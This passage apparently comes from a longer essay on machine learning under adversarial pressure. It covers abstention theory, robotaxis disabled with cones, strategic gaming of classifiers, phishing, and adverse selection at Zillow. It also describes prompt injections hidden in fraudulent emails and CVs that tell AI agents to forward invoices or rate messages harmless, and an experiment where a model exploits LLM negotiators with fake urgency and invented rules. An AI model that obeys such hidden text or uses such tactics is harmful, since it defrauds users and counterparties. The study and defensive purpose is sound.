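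More data also helps less when there is an opponent. A hundred times as many examples cuts the error rate only about tenfold, whereas it can cut it about a hundredfold without an opponent. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in general. The bound is useless for very flexible models unless there is an immense amount of data. With a *d* of one million, which a modern neural network can easily reach, the bank would need about 170 billion labeled payments to get back to 2.1%.

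Rejectron needs few rounds, at most 46 in the bank's case, but each round calls a program that finds the best rule in the class for a data set in which every training example appears about a million times or carries an equivalent weight. For many classes, no known program does this both quickly and reliably. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) replaced this program with one that only has to handle one-sided noise, and showed that the problem can't be reduced to anything easier. According to Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, even the replacement is probably too slow for some very simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms that remain practical as the number of features grows, for basic classes such as weighted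 sums with a threshold.

Klivans and colleagues made the task easier by letting the learner accept or reject the test data as a whole. The learner must almost always accept if the test inputs come from the training distribution, and whenever it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on the test data. For several classes of classifier, the learner can do this by comparing averages, variances and similar statistics of the test inputs with those of the training distribution, and rejecting if any differ too much. This is fast for classifiers based on weighted sums when the training inputs follow a bell curve, but for some other natural classes any such test takes exponential time.

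A bank could use this to decide whether last month's model still suits this month's payments. It works poorly as a filter against an adversary, who might add enough strange payments to get everyone's payments rejected.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A car has to act on each camera image as it arrives, without waiting to collect a large batch. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied a learner that must likewise answer or refuse each input as it arrives, and then sees the right answer. An adversary can inject any number of inputs among the ordinary ones, and the learner never finds out which are which. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer, but is penalized for refusing only when the input was ordinary.

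Suppose that payments above some unknown limit are fraudulent and all others are honest. The bank has seen an honest payment of €300 and a fraudulent one of €800, so the limit lies between them. If amounts are infinitely divisible, an opponent can keep sending payments from this gap and cause endless mistakes at a bank that labels every payment honest or fraudulent. But if he always picks the amount that splits the gap's ordinary payments in half, each mistake halves the share of ordinary payments that fall in the gap. After 20 mistakes, that share is below one in a million, and the bank can refuse everything in the gap with almost no effect on honest customers.

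Goel and colleagues extended this idea to every class with a finite VC dimension, provided that the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved the result. Over *T* inputs, and for any positive number *β* that the developer chooses, their learner satisfies

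$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\,\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)},\qquad \text{expected refusals of ordinary inputs}\le\frac{2T}{\beta}$$

The learner tracks a measure of its remaining uncertainty, which starts below (1 + *β*)*ᵈ* and never falls below 1. It answers only if a mistake would reduce this measure by at least a quarter, which limits how many mistakes it can make. When *d* is 11 and *T* and *β* are both a million, it makes at most 528 mistakes and refuses two ordinary inputs on average, even if the opponent adapts to everything it does.

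This guarantee depends on knowing the ordinary distribution almost perfectly. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that Goel and colleagues' method needs quantities that would naively take on the order of *Tᵈ* samples to estimate, which is 10⁶⁶ in this example. Edelman and Goel also proved that a learner without this knowledge must make on the order of √*T* errors, even for some classes with a *d* of 1.

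The proof divides a million inputs into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Only one block, chosen at random, contains ordinary inputs, and the learner can't tell which. Each time the learner refuses, it has a one-in-1,000 chance of turning away an ordinary input. If it answers before seeing the block's one revealing input, its chance of being wrong is also about one in 1,000. Over a million inputs, it makes on the order of 1,000 errors whether it refuses or answers.

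In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) gave the first guarantee for all classes of finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown. Under it, errors grow roughly as *T*^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(*dT*) and proved that no learner can improve on that rate. In the bank's case, this is about 3,300 errors if the unstated constant is 1.

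Both of these guarantees hold for every such class only if the opponent fixes his inputs in advance, and opponents in fraud usually adapt. Blanchard and colleagues prove a bound against adaptive opponents for weighted sums of *p* features, but it includes the term *p⁵*(log *T*)⁵. With ten features and a million inputs, this term is about 50 billion, so the bound guarantees nothing until the stream is vastly longer.

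### When refusal is what the opponent wants

In all these models of learning one input at a time, there is no penalty for refusing an injected input. That is reasonable for a bank that turns down a thief, but wrong for a car that stops in the middle of a road because somebody put something in front of its cameras.

In July 2023, an anonymous activist group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis in San Francisco. Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that a cone could disable a car, and that the group was campaigning against the expansion of the two companies' services. World Culture Pictorial quoted a San Francisco Standard report that the car switched on its hazard lights and stayed in "shutdown mode" until someone removed the cone or a technician reset the system.

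The traffic cone attack required no knowledge of machine learning. A reporter from the local news site Mission Local followed four people on bicycles who met at about 9:30 one Saturday evening and had reached their third and last car by 10:40. The fleets were small, with about 100 Waymo cars at any given time and 300 Cruise cars at night, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. But every car of the same make was likely to react the same way, and a cone is cheap and reusable.

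Neither company told KQED why a cone disabled its cars, so outsiders can't tell whether a detector had flagged something unfamiliar or a simpler rule had applied. Stopping may well have been the right response to an object on the bonnet. A safety engineer would count a controlled stop as a success, but so did the activists, who wanted to disable the cars. Both companies cited millions of driverless miles without a death or life-threatening injury, according to Northern California Public Media's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars*. That record covers crashes but doesn't show how easily a passer-by could take a car out of service.

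A stopped car can also endanger other people. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reported that stalled robotaxis had blocked busy junctions and sometimes emergency crews, and that the city's fire department had logged more than 60 incidents involving such cars since May 2022. The report didn't attribute those incidents to cones, but they show the harm that someone more malicious than the activists could cause by choosing where and when to force a stop.

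Opponents can make software refuse inputs in much the same way. Sehwag and colleagues altered harmless images so that a commercial moderation service classed them as objectionable with high confidence, which could get innocent material blocked. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have a similar weakness. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that earlier detectors flag attacked images of familiar things as unfamiliar, causing many false alarms.

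If people review the refused cases, an opponent can overload them. Suppose the bank's gate refuses 5,000 honest payments a day and its clerks can review 6,000. An opponent then sends 10,000 odd-looking payments a day between his own accounts, so he loses little money. The queue grows by 9,000 payments a day, and after a week honest customers' payments are waiting behind more than 60,000 others. The bank can hire more clerks or cap what each account may add to the queue. If it sets the gate to refuse fewer payments to clear the backlog, it lets through the payments the gate was meant to stop.

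## What fraudsters, competitors and enemies do in practice

The activists with traffic cones made an effort to make cars fail because it served their campaign. The argument against relying on familiar conditions assumes that other opponents will make a similar effort. Researchers have repeatedly shown, in laboratories and contests, that a determined attacker can find a system's errors. But thieves, competitors and armies have other ways to get what they want, and what they are known to have done varies greatly by field.

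### When it pays to change the input

Many people who try to influence a model's decision are not criminals. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical school that uses a statistical model to choose its pupils. Studies have found that children do better at school if their parents own many books, so the number of books should help the model predict how a child will do. But parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. They break no rule, yet they make the number of books a less reliable predictor.

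Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game with two moves. An institution publishes its classifier, and then each person decides whether to change the facts that the classifier uses. Changes cost money or effort, so people make them only when the cost is less than the gain from a better decision. If *g* is the gain and *c(x, x′)* is the cost of turning input *x* into *x′*, the inputs open to a person who starts at *x* are

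$$A(x)=\{x\}\cup\{x' : c(x,x')<g\}$$

Suppose the bank also makes small loans. Applicants with more than €5,000 in savings repay their loans, and the rest default. The bank checks an applicant's balance on one day, and an applicant can raise the balance for that day by borrowing from a moneylender at 10 cents per euro. The bank's loan is worth €300 to anyone who gets it, so it pays to borrow up to €3,000 from the moneylender to get it.

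| Real savings | Repays? | If the bank requires €5,000 | If the bank requires €8,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €1,500 | No | Would cost €350, stays out | Would cost €650, stays out |
| €4,000 | No | Pays €100, gets the loan | Would cost €400, stays out |
| €6,000 | Yes | Gets the loan | Pays €200, gets the loan |
| €9,000 | Yes | Gets the loan | Gets the loan |

With the natural threshold of €5,000, the bank lends to everyone who has more than €2,000. It can correct for this by adding the largest amount that anyone would find worth faking. If faking each euro costs *k*, the threshold becomes

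$$\tau = 5{,}000+\frac{g}{k}=5{,}000+\frac{300}{0.10}=8{,}000$$

The bank's decisions are then right again, but the customer with €6,000 has to pay a moneylender €200 to get a loan she already deserved. If she refuses to fake her balance, the bank turns her down. The correction also works only if the bank knows how much faking costs. If moneylenders halve their price to 5 cents, people can afford to fake €6,000, and everyone with more than €2,000 qualifies again.

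Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute a nearly optimal classifier when costs have a simple form like this one. They also proved that no efficient method can do so for every kind of cost if P and NP differ, as computer scientists have conjectured. On data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their classifier beat a standard one even when they had only a rough estimate of the spammers' costs. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports a larger effect. A classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to about 54%, little better than chance, once the people it judged could respond to it. A version that accounted for their true costs was about 80% accurate.

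In both studies the researchers calculated how people would respond instead of observing them. The results still show that an institution can sometimes stay accurate against people who choose their own inputs, if it knows roughly how much effort or money those choices take.

### How criminals get past working detectors

Most research on attacks assumes an opponent who computes gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter the model's answer. At a 2022 seminar, however, several people from industry told researchers that real attackers guess. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

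Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its deployed detector of phishing websites, fake pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages and left them for experts to judge. The vast majority of the pages they examined were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A small sample of the others used tricks known for decades.

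This evidence gives some support to the view that natural and adversarial failures are one problem. The criminals had chosen these pages to deceive, but the pages were also out of distribution in the ordinary sense, and more varied training data might have helped. However, the sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The most successful pages, which it classified as safe with high confidence, would not have reached the experts.

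Real systems are also harder to study from outside than the models in most experiments. In Facebook's spam filter, the first layers block attacks that need many attempts, and later layers mix machine learning with other methods. The final decision is delayed and combines several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made a difference. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders also can't see inside the models that detect network intruders or freely test inputs on them, and that simple changes made blindly are more practical than computed ones.

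An attacker's skill may matter more than computing power. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences on attacks against machine learning. Only three gave any costs in money and none counted people's working time, so the papers offer little guidance to a criminal comparing methods by cost.

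### Hidden text in fraudulent emails

Criminals have started to write emails meant to fool AI scanners as well as people. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 that contained hidden instructions for a language model to class the email as harmless. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that, by June 2026, almost all the prompt injection their company, Sublime Security, saw in real email was meant to make AI security tools judge a message harmless.

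*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud campaign that Sublime observed on October 22, 2026. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and contained invoices for about $88,000 from someone posing as a cybersecurity company. They also impersonated the recipient company's executives, included an invented earlier conversation, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. These tactics are ordinary in invoice fraud. The new element was an instruction, invisible to the controller, for any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the invoice to an address that looked like the company's accounts department.

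Forwarding an invoice to accounts is a normal task for such an agent, so a rule confining it to familiar work would not have stopped this attack or the thief's €490 payment. When Sublime tried the emails on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognised the trick and advised the user to report it. Trent reports no losses. Sublime sells protection against such emails. Its product page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, which lists the company's October 26 report, describes these attacks as fairly new and still changing quickly.

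A second security company, Barracuda, had described similar emails two weeks earlier. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that one message carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions that could lead an assistant to present the email as urgent. Barracuda's other examples included a CV with hidden text instructing an AI screening tool to rate the candidate ten out of ten. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

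These accounts show that criminals are trying the method but give much less evidence about whether it works. A researcher told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work." Darktrace, another security company, put the number of confirmed victims at a handful in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026). Some hidden text has nothing to do with AI agents. Microsoft (2026) searched email for concealed instructions to AI and instead found financial phishing messages that used the same concealment to get past filters.

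### Shopping agents and the theft from Binance

In September 2026, six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, warned that AI shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and privacy breaches, and published principles for developing the agents (Tuoi Tre News, *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026; Ofonagoro, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*, 2026). The banks were concerned that the agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, and that the technology was developing faster than consumer protection (Revell, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*, 2026).

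The banks made a forecast, which is weaker evidence than a count of losses. They know a great deal about payment fraud, but they also have a commercial interest in how other companies' software gets access to their customers' money. The agents they are concerned about do exist. In October, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents working inside customers' accounts.

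The year's largest theft involving an AI tool was from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency in late October 2026, according to *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026). *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the account Binance published on November 3. The hackers posed as recruiters and interviewed a Binance engineer, who downloaded a supposed test assignment that contained malicious software. From his computer they entered an internal AI tool and used it to compromise two colleagues' machines. Nine days later they used one colleague's stolen permissions to empty several of the exchange's online wallets within minutes.

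Binance said the hackers used stolen access. Nothing in its account suggests that they found an input the AI tool misjudged, and they might have done similar damage through any internal program with the same permissions. The theft is poor evidence about how AI tools handle unfamiliar inputs, but it does support limiting what such tools are allowed to do. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

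It is also consistent with attackers taking the easiest route. These hackers were patient and well organised and stood to gain billions, but they still began with a fake job interview.

### Opponents that learn from profit alone

A competitor doesn't have to break into anything, because doing business with a system already means supplying its inputs. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested how much a counterparty could gain by learning how an AI agent negotiates. They used four games of up to ten turns, in which players could exchange messages before committing themselves:

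- In the bargaining game, two players split 100 units. Each has costs of 30, so a deal leaves 40 units of profit to share, and no deal leaves both with nothing.
- In the auction, two bidders each value an item at 30. Both submit one secret bid, and the higher bidder pays what it bid.
- In the trading game, a buyer values a service at 80 and a seller can provide it for 40.
- In the shared project, each player gains 70 if their contributions add up to 100. If they fall short, both get their money back.

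The opponent was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with an ordinary instruction to maximise its own payoff. A program then rewrote the opponent's instructions in several ways, played each version against the target, kept the four that earned the most, and repeated this for five rounds. These settings allowed at most about 60 versions. Nobody told the opponent what an attack looked like, and its profit was the only feedback. The table gives its average profit over 20 games before and after the search, rounded to whole units.

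| Target model | Bargaining | Auction | Trade | Shared project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21 → 65 | 12 → 29 | 29 → 60 | 15 → 70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21 → 64 | 14 → 20 | 26 → 49 | 21 → 46 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22 → 58 | 7 → 24 | 25 → 49 | 17 → 39 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22 → 55 | 9 → 28 | 25 → 45 | 16 → 38 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21 → 42 | 4 → 27 | 20 → 41 | 20 → 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 → 39 | 8 → 17 | 18 → 37 | 17 → 31 |

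Before the search, the bargainers split the profit about evenly. Afterwards, all six targets made a loss on average, although they could have broken even by refusing every deal. GPT-OSS-120B took 5 of the 100 units and lost 25 per game. In the shared project, it paid the full 100 for something worth 70 to it, while the opponent paid nothing.

GPT-5.2 seems to have done better in bargaining, since its opponent's average profit stayed below 40 units, but it still lost an average of 13 units per game. A deal always creates 40 units of profit between the players, while their average profits add up to only 26. About a third of the games must therefore have ended without a deal. GPT-5.2 often refused to be exploited, but when it made a deal, it lost about 20 units on average.

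The opponent mostly used false urgency, invented rules and made-up limits on what it could accept. Some messages would look harmless to a filter for malicious instructions. Others were disguised as notices from the people running the test. This tactic may work better in an experiment than in a market, although a real seller could pose as a marketplace official.

The researchers then gave each target its worst games and asked it to write short rules for avoiding its mistakes. Every target made a profit in the bargaining game against the same opponent once those rules were added to its instructions, though only 2 to 9 units on average, compared with 20 for an even split. They report early evidence that most targets also held up against newly trained opponents, while a minority needed more rounds. These results are more encouraging than the attempts to repair KataGo, but the games are simple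 and most of the models were already well behind the leading ones at the time. The experiment shows that a company could exploit another's AI system with a general-purpose model and an automatic count of its profits, but not that companies are doing so.

### Adverse selection and Zillow Offers

A company that uses a model to set prices can lose money to its counterparties even if none of them studies the model. This can happen through *adverse selection*, in which people accept only the offers that the model has priced in their favour.

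Suppose a company uses a model to make offers for houses. Its estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors *e* that have a standard deviation *σ* of €20,000. Owners know what their houses are worth and accept any offer that is at least that high. The company then buys only the houses that its model has overvalued, and its average overpayment is

$$\mathbb{E}[e\mid e\ge 0]=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.8\,\sigma\approx €16{,}000$$

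If owners will give up €15,000 for a quick sale, the company can lower every offer by that amount. It still buys only the overvalued houses and loses about €1,000 on each. If it halves the model's errors, the average overpayment falls to €8,000 and it earns about €7,000 per house. A more accurate model therefore helps against this kind of opponent, as people who see one problem would expect.

Even if the company made offers only on ordinary three-bedroom houses in suburbs it knows well, owners would be more likely to accept the offers that were too high. A test on a random sample of houses would show an average error of zero, because the sample would include houses whose owners would have refused the offer.

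The standard cautionary tale is Zillow Offers, through which the American property website Zillow bought, repaired and resold houses. In November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the business, after writing down its unsold houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it then expected to get back. Adverse selection is a plausible cause, since the sellers knew more about their houses than Zillow did.

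Other causes are at least as plausible. One is natural drift, since house prices had risen unusually fast and then slowed, and Zillow's chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting them. Another is a business decision, since journalists reported that managers had raised offers in order to buy more houses. Rival companies faced sellers with the same advantage and stayed in business.

Zillow could have tested whether a market shift or adverse selection explained its loss by comparing the houses it bought with those whose owners turned it down. Overvaluing both groups equally would mean the market had moved, while overvaluing only the houses Zillow bought would mean owners had accepted the offers that were too high. Without that comparison, Zillow Offers shows how a business can be exposed to adverse selection, but not that adverse selection caused the loss.

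### Altered road signs and commercial cars

Researchers have for years altered road signs to fool cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on other cars. They rented or borrowed four recent cars from popular brands and tried three published attacks meant to keep a car from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. They designed each attack on two publicly available AI models because the cars' own software is secret.

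The researchers tested 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, running each one three times. In 28 of them, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, it missed the sign every time. The attacks thus succeeded in 6.7% of cases, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for their attacks on new models.

The researchers suspect that part of the difference comes from memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for a second and kept it in mind until they had passed it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could notice it. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, an attack needs to work only once. If it succeeds at each of *n* moments with probability *a*, independently of the others, then

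$$P(\text{hide a real sign})=a^n,\qquad P(\text{show a false one})=1-(1-a)^n$$

If the attack has a 50% chance of working at each of ten moments (*a* = 50%), the attacker hides a real sign in about one in a thousand drives but shows a false one in 99.9% of them. Successive camera images are similar, so the moments aren't fully independent and the true gap would be smaller. An engineer who added memory to keep real signs from vanishing would still have made false signs easier to plant.

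Memory can't fully explain these results, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that failed had it. The attacks may have transferred badly to most of the cars' software.

The 6.7% average is reassuring for a manufacturer, but someone who wants to make cars run a particular stop sign would care that two of the published methods worked on one popular model in every run. The tests were also run in easy conditions, with cars driving at 5 mph across a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They measured what a car displayed to its driver, who could still see the sign and brake, whereas covering the sign with a bag could hide it from both the car and the driver.

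### Decoys and disguises in war

Armies used decoys long before target recognition was automated, so most reports of decoys aren't evidence about AI. In 2022, Ukrainian officials said that wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn Russian cruise missiles. Those copies mainly had to fool people watching drone images, and the claim benefited Ukraine.

Satellite photographs from 2023 showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect against drones. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned tyres on wings as an example of something that makes it hard for many image-recognition models to identify an aircraft. Outsiders have only inferred the tyres' purpose, and no public evidence shows that a missile missed a bomber because of them.

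The best-known story about fooling a military AI system comes from an official at DARPA, the American military's research agency, who described an exercise to the writer Paul Scharre. Engineers had trained a detector to spot people by having it observe marines walking around for several days. Eight marines who had seen the detector in use then tried to reach it unnoticed, and all of them succeeded. Two turned somersaults, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a small fir tree. The marines deliberately pushed the system out of distribution by approaching in ways its training data didn't include. The account rests on the official's recollection, not on a published experiment.

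Better evidence may exist in secret, since armies want to keep using disguises that work and have little reason to reveal that their weapons have hit decoys. Public accounts therefore can't show how often disguises defeat automated recognition. But they show soldiers trying to deceive whatever is looking for them, which makes Danks's assumption about motive hard to doubt.

### Counting attacks and accidents

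Some engineers would conclude from this record that companies should worry less about opponents. Practitioners surveyed for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) reported fewer security incidents involving machine learning than ordinary ones. Raff and colleagues found that academics who meant no harm had carried out many of the supposedly real-world attacks, and that it was often unclear who else would attempt them. Drivers face bad weather every day, and customers make unusual purchases every December. A company with a limited budget might prevent more harm by first fixing the failures that these ordinary changes cause.

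Attacks may well be rare for a driverless car in ordinary traffic, but they are clearly common for an email filter. According to the email company Paubox, Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026. Somebody sent each of them hoping it would get through, and few of the senders needed mathematics. Computed changes to images are very rare outside research, but if "attack" means any input that someone chose in order to profit from an error, attacks are most of what a phishing detector is there to catch.

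Incident counts are more likely to miss attacks than accidents. A customer complains when the bank wrongly blocks her payment, but an applicant who faked his savings has no reason to report it, and if he defaults, the bank records an ordinary bad loan. Suppose a bank knows of 1,000 accidental errors and 100 successful deceptions in a year. If it hears about every error but recognises only one deception in 20, there were 2,000 deceptions, twice the number of errors. Security companies' figures, however, can overstate the problem, because they often count attempts and the companies sell protection.

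Even an accurate count would describe the past, when AI systems had less authority. A thief gains little by fooling an agent that can only summarise an invoice, but could take the full $88,000 from one that can pay it, which justifies a longer search for errors. The potential gain grows with each company that runs the same agent. AI also makes the search easier. In the four games, a general-purpose model found ways to exploit five other models and a copy of itself after trying a few dozen sets of instructions against each, without a person devising the tricks. The targets could write their own defensive rules with almost as little effort, but only from games they had already lost.
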